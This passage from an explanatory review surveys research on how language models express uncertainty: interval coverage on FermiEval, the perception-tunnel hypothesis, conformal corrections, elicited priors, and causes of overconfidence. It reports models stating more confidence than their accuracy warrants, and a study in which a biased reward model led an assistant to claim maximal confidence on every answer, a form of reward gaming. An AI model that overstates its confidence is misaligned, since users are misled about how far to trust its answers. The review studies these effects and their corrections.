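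The scores also put an upper limit on the average size of the misses. GPT-4o-mini averaged 237.6 at the 99% level. If that score came entirely from misses and not from the width of the ranges, the average distance would be 237.6/200, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, over all questions. Only 36% of the ranges missed, so the average miss was at most 3.3 orders of magnitude, and probably not far below that. A few very large misses may account for much of this average.

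### Does the answer key lower the measured coverage?

Some of the misses come from errors in FermiEval's answer key. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a US penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering the state takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> pennies. The key gives 10<sup>13</sup>. A model that gave a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> would be right, but FermiEval would count its answer as a miss.

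Another question is about the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour. The force is about 620 newtons if the racket touches the ball for five milliseconds and 310 if the contact lasts ten. The nearest powers of ten are 10<sup>3</sup> and 10<sup>2</sup>, so the right answer depends on a contact time that the question doesn't specify. Both questions are among the four examples that Epstein and colleagues print. They do not report an audit of the answer key, so it is unknown how much such problems affect the results.

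However, errors in the answer key could explain the whole gap only if the key fell outside a sound 99% range on about a third of the questions. A second experiment makes that unlikely. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number, read the token probabilities of the possible answers, and built a set by adding the most probable numbers one by one until their total probability passed the requested level. These sets contained the key's answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. With the same model and key, coverage at the 99% level was 26 points higher than for the ranges the model wrote out. The comparison is not clean, because wider sets would also include a key answer that is off by one, but it suggests the written ranges were too narrow even by the model's own token probabilities.

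### The perception tunnel

To explain why coverage stays flat when the request changes, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a full probability distribution over possible answers but uses only a slice of it in each response, as if that slice were the whole distribution. They call this the perception tunnel. The slice starts at a random point and holds a fraction β of the total probability.

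Take β = 0.65 and a slice that runs from the 20th to the 85th percentile of the full belief. Asked for a 90% range, the model cuts 5% of the slice from each end, which is 3.25 percentile points. Its range then runs from the 23.25th to the 81.75th percentile and holds 58.5% of the full belief. In general, for a slice that starts at *I*, the two ends of the range lie at

$$I + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad I + \beta\Bigl(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\Bigr)$$

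and the probability between them is β(1 − α). If the full belief is sound, that is also the expected coverage. (The paper's appendix has (1 − α)/β at this point, which can exceed 1 and must be a slip.) As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches β and can go no higher.

The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with this prediction and with a simpler one, in which beliefs follow a bell curve and every range is too narrow by the same proportion. That proportion, about 45%, is chosen to match the result at the 90% level.

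| Level requested | Observed coverage | Perception tunnel, β = 0.65 | Bell curve, ranges 45% too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 61.8% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 64.4% | 84% |

The bell curve fails badly at the 99% level. The tunnel does better, and with 500 test questions its errors of three to five percentage points are only one or two standard errors. But a simpler explanation fits at least as well. GPT-4o-mini may give much the same range whatever confidence level is requested. A constant coverage of 62% is within three percentage points of all three results.

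Asking the model for ranges at lower confidence levels would distinguish between these two explanations. For a 50% range, coverage would be 32.5% under the tunnel explanation, but still about 62% if the model ignores the requested level.

Repetition offers a stricter test. If the slice really moves at random, asking the same question many times should produce ranges that shift about. Epstein and colleagues prove that the shifts carry enough information to recover the full belief. The lower end of the range is equally likely to be anywhere between αβ/2 and 1 − β + αβ/2 of the full belief, so the α/2 quantile of many lower ends lies at

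$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

An honest range would begin here, whatever the value of β. An experimenter could therefore ask each question several hundred times, take the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends, and check whether the resulting ranges contain the true value for 99% of the questions. Epstein and colleagues do not report this experiment. Without it, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because they allow β to differ for every model and question.

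Evidence from newer models mildly favours the tunnel. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges on questions drawn from the news. All three models widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, and the shortfall between promised and actual coverage grew with the level. The tunnel predicts this growth, since it puts the shortfall at (1 − β)(1 − α). If the models' beliefs followed a bell curve and their ranges were too narrow by a fixed proportion, the shortfall would shrink at these levels. However, a belief that gives too little weight to rare, very large errors could also produce a growing shortfall, without any slice.

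GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities raise doubt about the other half of the hypothesis, that the model's full belief is well calibrated. If the probabilities represent that belief, the 99% sets should have contained the answer 99% of the time, but they contained it 90% of the time. Some of the difference may come from errors in the answer key or from having access to only the 20 most probable tokens.

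### Widening the ranges with known answers

Whatever the cause, ranges that are too narrow can be widened. Conformal prediction does this with an amount learned from questions whose answers are known, and it needs no theory of why the ranges are wrong. Epstein and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Collect the model's range for each of *n* questions with known answers.
2. Record how far each true value *y* lies outside its range, as *s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*). The result is negative when the range contains the true value.
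3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and pick number *k*, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

With 500 known answers and a 99% target, *k* is 496, so the correction is the fifth-largest miss. If a new question resembles the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the correction is therefore at least 496/501, or just over 99%.

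Corrected coverage was close to the requested level for all the commercial models, and the Winkler scores on the test questions improved in every case:

| Level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 → 21.6 | 27.9 → 20.8 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 63.7 → 43.6 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 321.9 → 122.2 | 237.6 → 109.0 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a 54% improvement at the 99% level, while the main text gives 59.4%. The 59.4% figure is the average over the three models, and the 54% figure matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone.

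The corrected ranges score better but can still be too wide to be useful. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini still scores 109. If 1% of its corrected ranges miss the true value, as intended, this score equals the average width plus twice the average distance of those misses. The average range must then span more than 54 orders of magnitude, unless the misses are more than 27 orders of magnitude outside the range on average. Ranges that wide can contain the true value as often as promised, but they give the user almost no information. They are so wide because the method adds the same amount to every range, and at a 99% target a handful of very wrong answers determines that amount. At the 90% level, the average width is at most 21 orders of magnitude and probably well below that.

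The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble those used to learn the correction. A correction learned from school-competition puzzles has no guarantee of working for drug doses or construction costs. Even on similar questions, the guarantee holds only on average. Ranges could miss the true value far too often on one topic and too rarely on another while the overall miss rate stayed at 1%.

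### Estimates of population statistics

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, scaled the correction to each range instead of widening all ranges by the same amount. On questions with known answers, they divided each estimate's error by the width of its range. They then multiplied the widths of new ranges by a high quantile of these ratios, so ranges that start out narrow stay narrower than the others. This helps only if the model's errors tend to be smaller when its ranges are narrower.

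Hobor and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Before correction, the ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort, which was the worst result in any of these studies. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage. The correction brought coverage near 95% in most cases, but it relied on at most 30 known answers for each combination of model, effort and dataset. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the single worst ratio sets the multiplier.

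The wording of the questions may have made the models look worse than they are. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and "a 95% confidence interval", but did not define "extremely high". In a survey report, a confidence interval covers only the error from sampling a limited number of people, so it is narrow for a large survey. A model that imitated such reports would give a narrow range around a guess. Hobor and colleagues did not test other wordings, so how much this matters is unknown.

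Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, told models more explicitly to express uncertainty about the population figure itself, and asked for a whole distribution instead of a range. They wanted a prior, a distribution that describes what an analyst believes before seeing the data and that the analyst updates as data arrive. Human experts usually supply priors in structured interviews, which are slow and expensive. A language model trained on much of the relevant literature might be a cheap substitute.

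An overconfident prior is harmful because it is hard to correct with new data. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked models to play the expert and measured the strength of a prior by its effective sample size, the number of observations it counts for. For a proportion, the usual prior is a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and an effective sample size of *a* + *b*. Suppose a model's prior mean for the share of patients who respond to a treatment is 30%, the true share is 50%, and a trial finds 10 responders among 20 patients. The updated estimate is (30 + 10)/(100 + 20), or 33%, if the prior counts for 100 patients, and (1.5 + 10)/(5 + 20), or 46%, if it counts for five.

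OpenEstimate tested language models on 178 statistics that Renda and colleagues computed from three datasets: 43 from Glassdoor (jobs and salaries), 61 from PitchBook (company finance) and 74 from NHANES (a US health survey). Most of the statistics, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, combine randomly chosen conditions, so the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. For comparison, the researchers also estimated each statistic from only five records drawn from the relevant group. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those of the five-record estimates, and some were much larger.

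Distributions from OpenAI's o4-mini were more accurate than estimates from five records for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Against estimates from 30 records, the shares were 38%, 51% and 9%. Still, combining o4-mini's distribution with 30 records gave a better estimate than the records alone for 82% of the finance statistics, 70% of the job statistics and only half of the health statistics.

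Renda and colleagues found that the models were overconfident in two of three datasets, giving distributions that were too narrow. They plotted how many true values fell within a given number of standard deviations of the model's mean. For a normal distribution, 80% should fall within about 1.3 standard deviations. On the finance statistics, even the best models needed more than two to reach 80%, and too many true values fell in the lowest and highest quarters of the distribution, as happens when distributions are too narrow. The health distributions were also too narrow overall, but the job distributions were too wide. In all three datasets, the models tended to guess too high.

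Wide distributions did not make the job estimates good. Renda and colleagues scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2\, dx$$

*F*(*x*) is the model's probability that the true value *y* is at most *x*, and the bracketed term is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalises both inaccuracy and needless width. o4-mini's score was 2.4 times as bad as that of the five records on the job statistics, 1.2 times as bad on health, and about equal on finance.

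Confidence was only weakly linked to accuracy overall. Narrower distributions tended to be more accurate on the health statistics, but on the other two datasets a user could not have reliably picked out the better estimates by looking for narrow distributions. Changing the prompt, temperature setting or reasoning effort made little difference.

### Tests on the models of 2026

FermiEval and OpenEstimate tested models that are now old. Qin and Andriushchenko's main test asked 11 later models 1,000 questions about quantities reported in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a fixed archive of earlier articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from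 the same company, but even the best model's ranges missed the true value about twice as often as the 10% expected.

Coverage depended heavily on the size of the true value. For true values between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%, but for values above 100,000, most were below 65%. The models did give wider ranges, relative to the true value, when their estimates were further off, so a range's width was some indication of the error. Coverage was also lower when the prompt asked for a range without naming a probability, falling from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A range that a chatbot offers unprompted may therefore be less reliable than one that a user requests at a stated probability.

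Ranges can also be too narrow when a model computes them from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated datasets where the true effects were known. The models wrote and ran code to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both an ordinary and a harder set of tasks. In three-quarters of the misses, the range was centred near the true effect but was too narrow to contain it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ordinary tasks but fourth on the harder ones, where its ranges were weaker than its point estimates.

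In these tasks, the models often had only noisy measurements of the relevant variables. The textbook formula for a margin of error covers chance variation in the sample but not the extra uncertainty from poor measurement. A model that applied it unchanged would produce this pattern of good estimates with narrow ranges. If so, the cause is the model's statistical method rather than a perception tunnel.

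The clearest counter-example comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of experiments and asked them to forecast the results. The models had no web access, and the results had first appeared after each model's reported training cutoff. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the models gave 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% range. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and none of these rates differed significantly from 80%. Only GPT-5.1 clearly fell short, at 65.3%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so readers could use the width to tell which forecasts to trust less.

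These figures are less precise than the number of questions would suggest. When one result from an experiment is surprising, the others tend to be too, so precision depends more on the number of papers. GPT-6 Astra's ranges were tested against results from only 21 papers, and modest overconfidence could go undetected in a sample of that size.

Newer models are only part of the reason for the good result. GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short on both the experiments and the news questions, where its 90% ranges contained the true value 74.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16 points short on the news questions but at most five points short on the experiments, so something about the task or the request made a difference for that model. Vivalt's prompt included an instruction to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the study. The experimental results may also be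 easier to bound, because most effects in such experiments are small when expressed in standard deviations, and a model trained on many economics papers can learn how much they usually vary. Answers to the news questions range from single digits to the hundreds of thousands and beyond.

An 80% target is also easier to meet than the targets models missed in FermiEval. An 80% range does not show how far beyond its ends the true value might lie, which is what matters to someone planning for a flood or a budget overrun. None of the 2026 studies tested 99% ranges, so it is unknown whether the newest models can describe rare outcomes any better than GPT-4o-mini did.

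## Why do models report more confidence than their accuracy warrants?

In the hard-easy effect, stated confidence is often too high and changes too little with difficulty. These two problems may have different causes, and several proposed explanations account for only one of them.

Researchers have looked for causes in post-training, the chat format, the network's internal components and the limits of models' self-knowledge. Xiong and colleagues also suggested that models imitate the way people express certainty. The perception-tunnel hypothesis tries to explain overconfidence in ranges.

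### Confidence before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, and continues with training on people's preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

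The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the token probability of each option letter. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
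|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The chat template added another 0.027 to ECE. In each family, ECE rose less than half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. For Gemma, it rose by 0.120 in the larger model and 0.322 in the smaller. The effect may therefore be weaker in the biggest commercial models, but checking this requires the base versions, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release.

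The higher ECE means that these probabilities became too extreme. A post-trained model might put 99% on one letter when 80% was warranted, and almost nothing on the other three. The probabilities cannot have been too high on average, because those of the four options add up to at most 100%. Their average is therefore at most 25%, which is also the share of options that are right.

Stated confidence has no such limit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models for a separate percentage for each of the four options. The base models were already poorly calibrated on this test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.393, which rose to 0.548 after post-training and 0.608 with the chat template.

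Post-training looks less harmful when the model rates only the answer it has chosen. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three question sets. Post-training raised stated confidence and worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all nine combinations. But it improved the calibration of stated confidence in six, because most of the base models' stated confidence had been too low. On easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 82.2% right both before and after post-training, while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% (33 points too low) to 90.4% (eight points too high).

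Both studies found that post-trained models state more confidence. Whether this harms calibration depends on how many of the rated answers are right. With four options per question, 25% of them are right, so almost any increase in confidence adds calibration error. Proskurina and colleagues' models got between 57% and 85% right, so a moderate increase could improve calibration. The post-trained Qwen2.5 model stayed underconfident on all three sets, so post-training did not always produce overconfidence.

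### Reward models that favour high figures

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, proposed a cause in the stage of post-training that uses preferences. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *R* so that the answer people chose, *y<sub>c</sub>*, outscores the one they rejected, *y<sub>r</sub>*. For a prompt *x*, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

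where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The assistant then trains to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, the assistant will learn to express confidence.

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy better, even when the answer was the rejected one in its original pair. Preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores, so the reward models cannot have learned this directly from people choosing high numbers. They must have generalised from something else, possibly a preference for assured prose.

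The bias matters only if training on the scores raises confidence. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), and equals that sum if the model is never underconfident.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
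| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.589 |
| Then preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.582 |
| Then preference training with confidence figures | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89.1% | 0.557 |
| The same, with a corrected reward formula | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% | 0.584 |

Ordinary preference training mostly improved Llama3-8B's calibration in Leng and colleagues' results, although they write that such training worsens calibration. Expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. The model's confidence was probably already above 90% on these questions after instruction tuning, so preference training had little room to raise it.

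The bias had a much clearer effect when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence figure, which the reward model then scored along with the answer. Confidence rose almost to the maximum, and AUROC fell nearly to chance. On arithmetic problems, accuracy and ECE added up to exactly 100% and AUROC was exactly 0.5, as would happen if the model reported a confidence of 10 out of 10 for every answer. A biased reward model can therefore produce extreme overconfidence, but this experiment doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in released models comes from this bias, since their training may include few such prompts.

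The corrections provide further evidence about the cause. One retrained the reward model to prefer high figures on chosen answers and low figures on rejected ones. The other kept the reward model and changed the reward to

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where *r̂* is the answer's score without its confidence figure, *r̄* is a running average of such scores, *s* is the stated confidence and *w* is 2. A high figure now earns extra reward on a better-than-average answer and costs reward on a worse one. Both corrections reduced ECE, so the bias was probably responsible in this experiment. But on CommonsenseQA neither raised AUROC above its level before preference training, so the figures became lower without becoming more informative. The formula also gives a model no reason to state an honest 70%. Because the reward changes in a straight line with *s*, the best strategy is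 to state 100% whenever the answer is likely to score above average and 0% otherwise.

### Why later training may not fix it

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to another incentive. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. This can explain why models answer questions they should decline, but not why a model would give its guess 95% confidence instead of 30%, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score when only right answers count. This scoring leaves overconfidence uncorrected, but the overconfidence must have another cause.

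Rewarding calibration directly can fail to correct overconfidence if the model starts out stating only a narrow range of confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reasoning models whose stated confidence stayed concentrated throughout training, even though the reward penalised miscalibration. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 40% has few chances to learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

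After this training, mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. Starting with supervised training on a wider range of confidence targets improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods tested. These targets were based partly on how often the model got each question right.

### The same answer in two places

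The chat template had a small effect on token probabilities, but an answer's position in a chat has a much larger effect on the model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers in two positions. In one, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the user gave both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer".

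They measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", and as the token probability of "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. All three were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, a pattern the researchers call ownership bias. These are the averages for the six open models on MMLU:

| Method | Extra confidence as the model's own | ECE, model's → user's | Brier score, model's → user's |
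|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Labels | 26.8 points | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

This suggests a correction that needs no retraining. After the model answers, the software can put the answer in a user message and ask the model there how confident it is that the answer is correct. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.098 to 0.261 on average, depending on the method.

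The corrected figures were still poor. Stating 25% for every option would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The corrected percentages did far worse than this, and only the labels had a slightly better average Brier score. That average depends on the two Qwen models, which scored 0.060 and 0.064, while the other four averaged 0.241.

The multiple-choice test may also exaggerate the benefit. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so three-quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. Lowering confidence in such answers almost always reduces ECE. But ECE also fell by an average of 0.063 to 0.181 when the models rated a single answer to an open-ended question, so the benefit doesn't come only from rating unlikely options.

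The researchers propose that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. But the two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer, and the change from "your answer" to "the answer" may account for some of the difference in confidence. Michael and colleagues told the models that the supplied answers were the models' own, which could also have inflated the HaluEval results described earlier.

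### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the internals of two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure whether a model favored high or low numbers before it wrote one, the researchers took its average raw score for a set of high numbers and subtracted its average for a set of low ones.

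They then replaced wrong answers with the true ones, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. The researchers used the cases where the leaning towards high numbers fell sharply to trace which connections in the network had produced it. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections were enough to reproduce over 70% of the signal, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same across the three question sets.

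To test whether these components cause overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues changed their activity while the model was stating its confidence. They calculated the average difference *v* between a component's activity with the model's wrong answer and with the true answer in its place, then subtracted a fraction α of it:

$$\hat{h} = h - \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the component's normal activity. Adjusting ten components in this way reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The reductions on MMLU were smaller, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

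Completely replacing the components' activity with an average lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Partial replacement (α = 0.5) gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so complete replacement must have made the confidence figures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

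A standard method uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy. It gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either intervention in all four comparisons, so the interventions are more useful as evidence about the cause of overconfidence than as a way to correct it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the components respond to the truth of an answer. They replaced Qwen's wrong answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with four kinds of alternative.

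| Replacement | Example | Average change in leaning towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

The leaning fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd, so the components seem to respond to which answer the model gave and hardly to whether it is right. All the replacements also appeared in the assistant's turn, where ownership bias should raise confidence in an answer. The leaning still fell, so position cannot be the whole explanation, and a model seems to place additional confidence in the answer it actually chose.

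However, Zhao and colleagues based this finding on a selected group of errors, in which inserting the truth lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and the top ten components were completely different. The components they identified can explain some confident errors, but the models' confidence is not always insensitive to truth.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation between accuracy and stated confidence. The models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the one associated with stated confidence. Adjusting stated confidence to match the accuracy signal substantially reduced calibration error. Adjustments derived from base models also worked on post-trained ones, which suggests that post-training changes an existing mechanism instead of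 creating a new one.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may be a better measure of its commitment to an answer than of whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they rated their confidence.

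Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether its answer was right and whether it gave or withheld that answer. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for whether the model gave its answer than for whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

This gap could exist even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model answered whenever its estimate was above 60%, the estimate would perfectly predict whether the model answered, but not whether the answer was right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not use extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64 for the confidence labels) but not whether it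 was correct (0.49). A noisy estimate of correctness would not produce this pattern if token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether it is right.

The same gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations for four reasoning models. The test for noise is weaker for these models because the token probability of a final answer doesn't reflect much of the uncertainty in the reasoning that led to it.

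These AUROC results explain why confidence is a poor guide to truth, but not why it is too high. Willingness to answer may be part of the reason. On a set of factual questions, Gemma 4 withheld only about 15% of its answers, while none of the four non-reasoning models got more than 65% right. If Gemma 4's stated confidence reflected how willing it was to answer, that confidence would be too high.

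### What models can tell about their own ability

Another explanation is that models have little information about their own particular abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six question sets. In the main test, before trying to answer a question, each model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could.

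If models can judge their own ability, a model that reports it can answer a question should do better on that question than a model that reports it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. These weak correlations disappeared when the researchers compared models with similar overall accuracy.

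A set of school-competition mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained among models of similar accuracy. The correlation came from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before reporting the result. This may partly explain why reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval, where a model can calculate the probability. Working out the answer first would help less with an obscure fact, which a model either recalls or doesn't.

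Models instead seem to share a rough sense of which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict their success. The average judgement of all the models was a better predictor in six of seven comparisons. But this shared sense was much less useful on questions that divided the models. On general knowledge, its correlation with actual difficulty fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting excluded questions that nearly every model got right or wrong, or on which nearly every model gave the same yes-or-no judgement.

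If confidence depends mainly on how hard a question looks, weak and strong models will report similar confidence. This would fit the results on the logic puzzles described earlier, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 reported almost the same confidence despite very different accuracy. However, Moran and Whiting mostly tested a single yes-or-no judgement made before the model answered. A percentage given afterwards could contain more information about the model's ability.

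### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together. If a model has only a rough estimate of its own ability, its confidence will change too little with the difficulty of the question. Post-training and ownership can then raise its confidence on all questions, making it overconfident on more of them. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, can still be underconfident, because developers use different training methods and post-training need not raise confidence by the same amount each time. Ownership may be a product of post-training, but the experiments with answers in the assistant's turn used only post-trained models, so they can't test this.

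Researchers disagree mainly about whether models have better information about their accuracy than they report. In the non-reasoning models Kumaran studied, token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Moran and Whiting also found unused information in models' written reasoning. On three of six question sets, a simple statistical model based on features of that reasoning, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the models' own judgements did.

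But Kumaran could predict correctness from Gemma 4's internal activity with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as from its token probabilities and stated confidence combined. The stated confidence leaves out some available information, but perhaps not enough to identify most errors. Better reporting could recover that information. To identify more errors than this information allows, a model would need to know more or work through the question.

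The evidence for reward-model bias and for specific overconfidence components comes only from small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons of base and post-trained models include models with up to 70 billion parameters, all of them open. The evidence for the ownership effect is broader because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2, which gave an answer 7.6 to 22.2 points more confidence when it was presented as its own. The studies of commitment and self-knowledge included several commercial models, although Kumaran could examine internal activity only in two open Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

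## How sure do people think a model is when it shows no number?

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that users don't usually ask a chatbot for a confidence figure, so they have to judge how sure the model is from the answer itself. They may go by a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", the length of the explanation, or how fluent the prose is.

These cues can mislead readers even if the model has useful information about its own accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models reported with confidence computed from their token probabilities. For individual answers, the two were only weakly related on average. Readers may therefore learn little about a model's internal confidence from its words.

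### Judging an answer by its explanation

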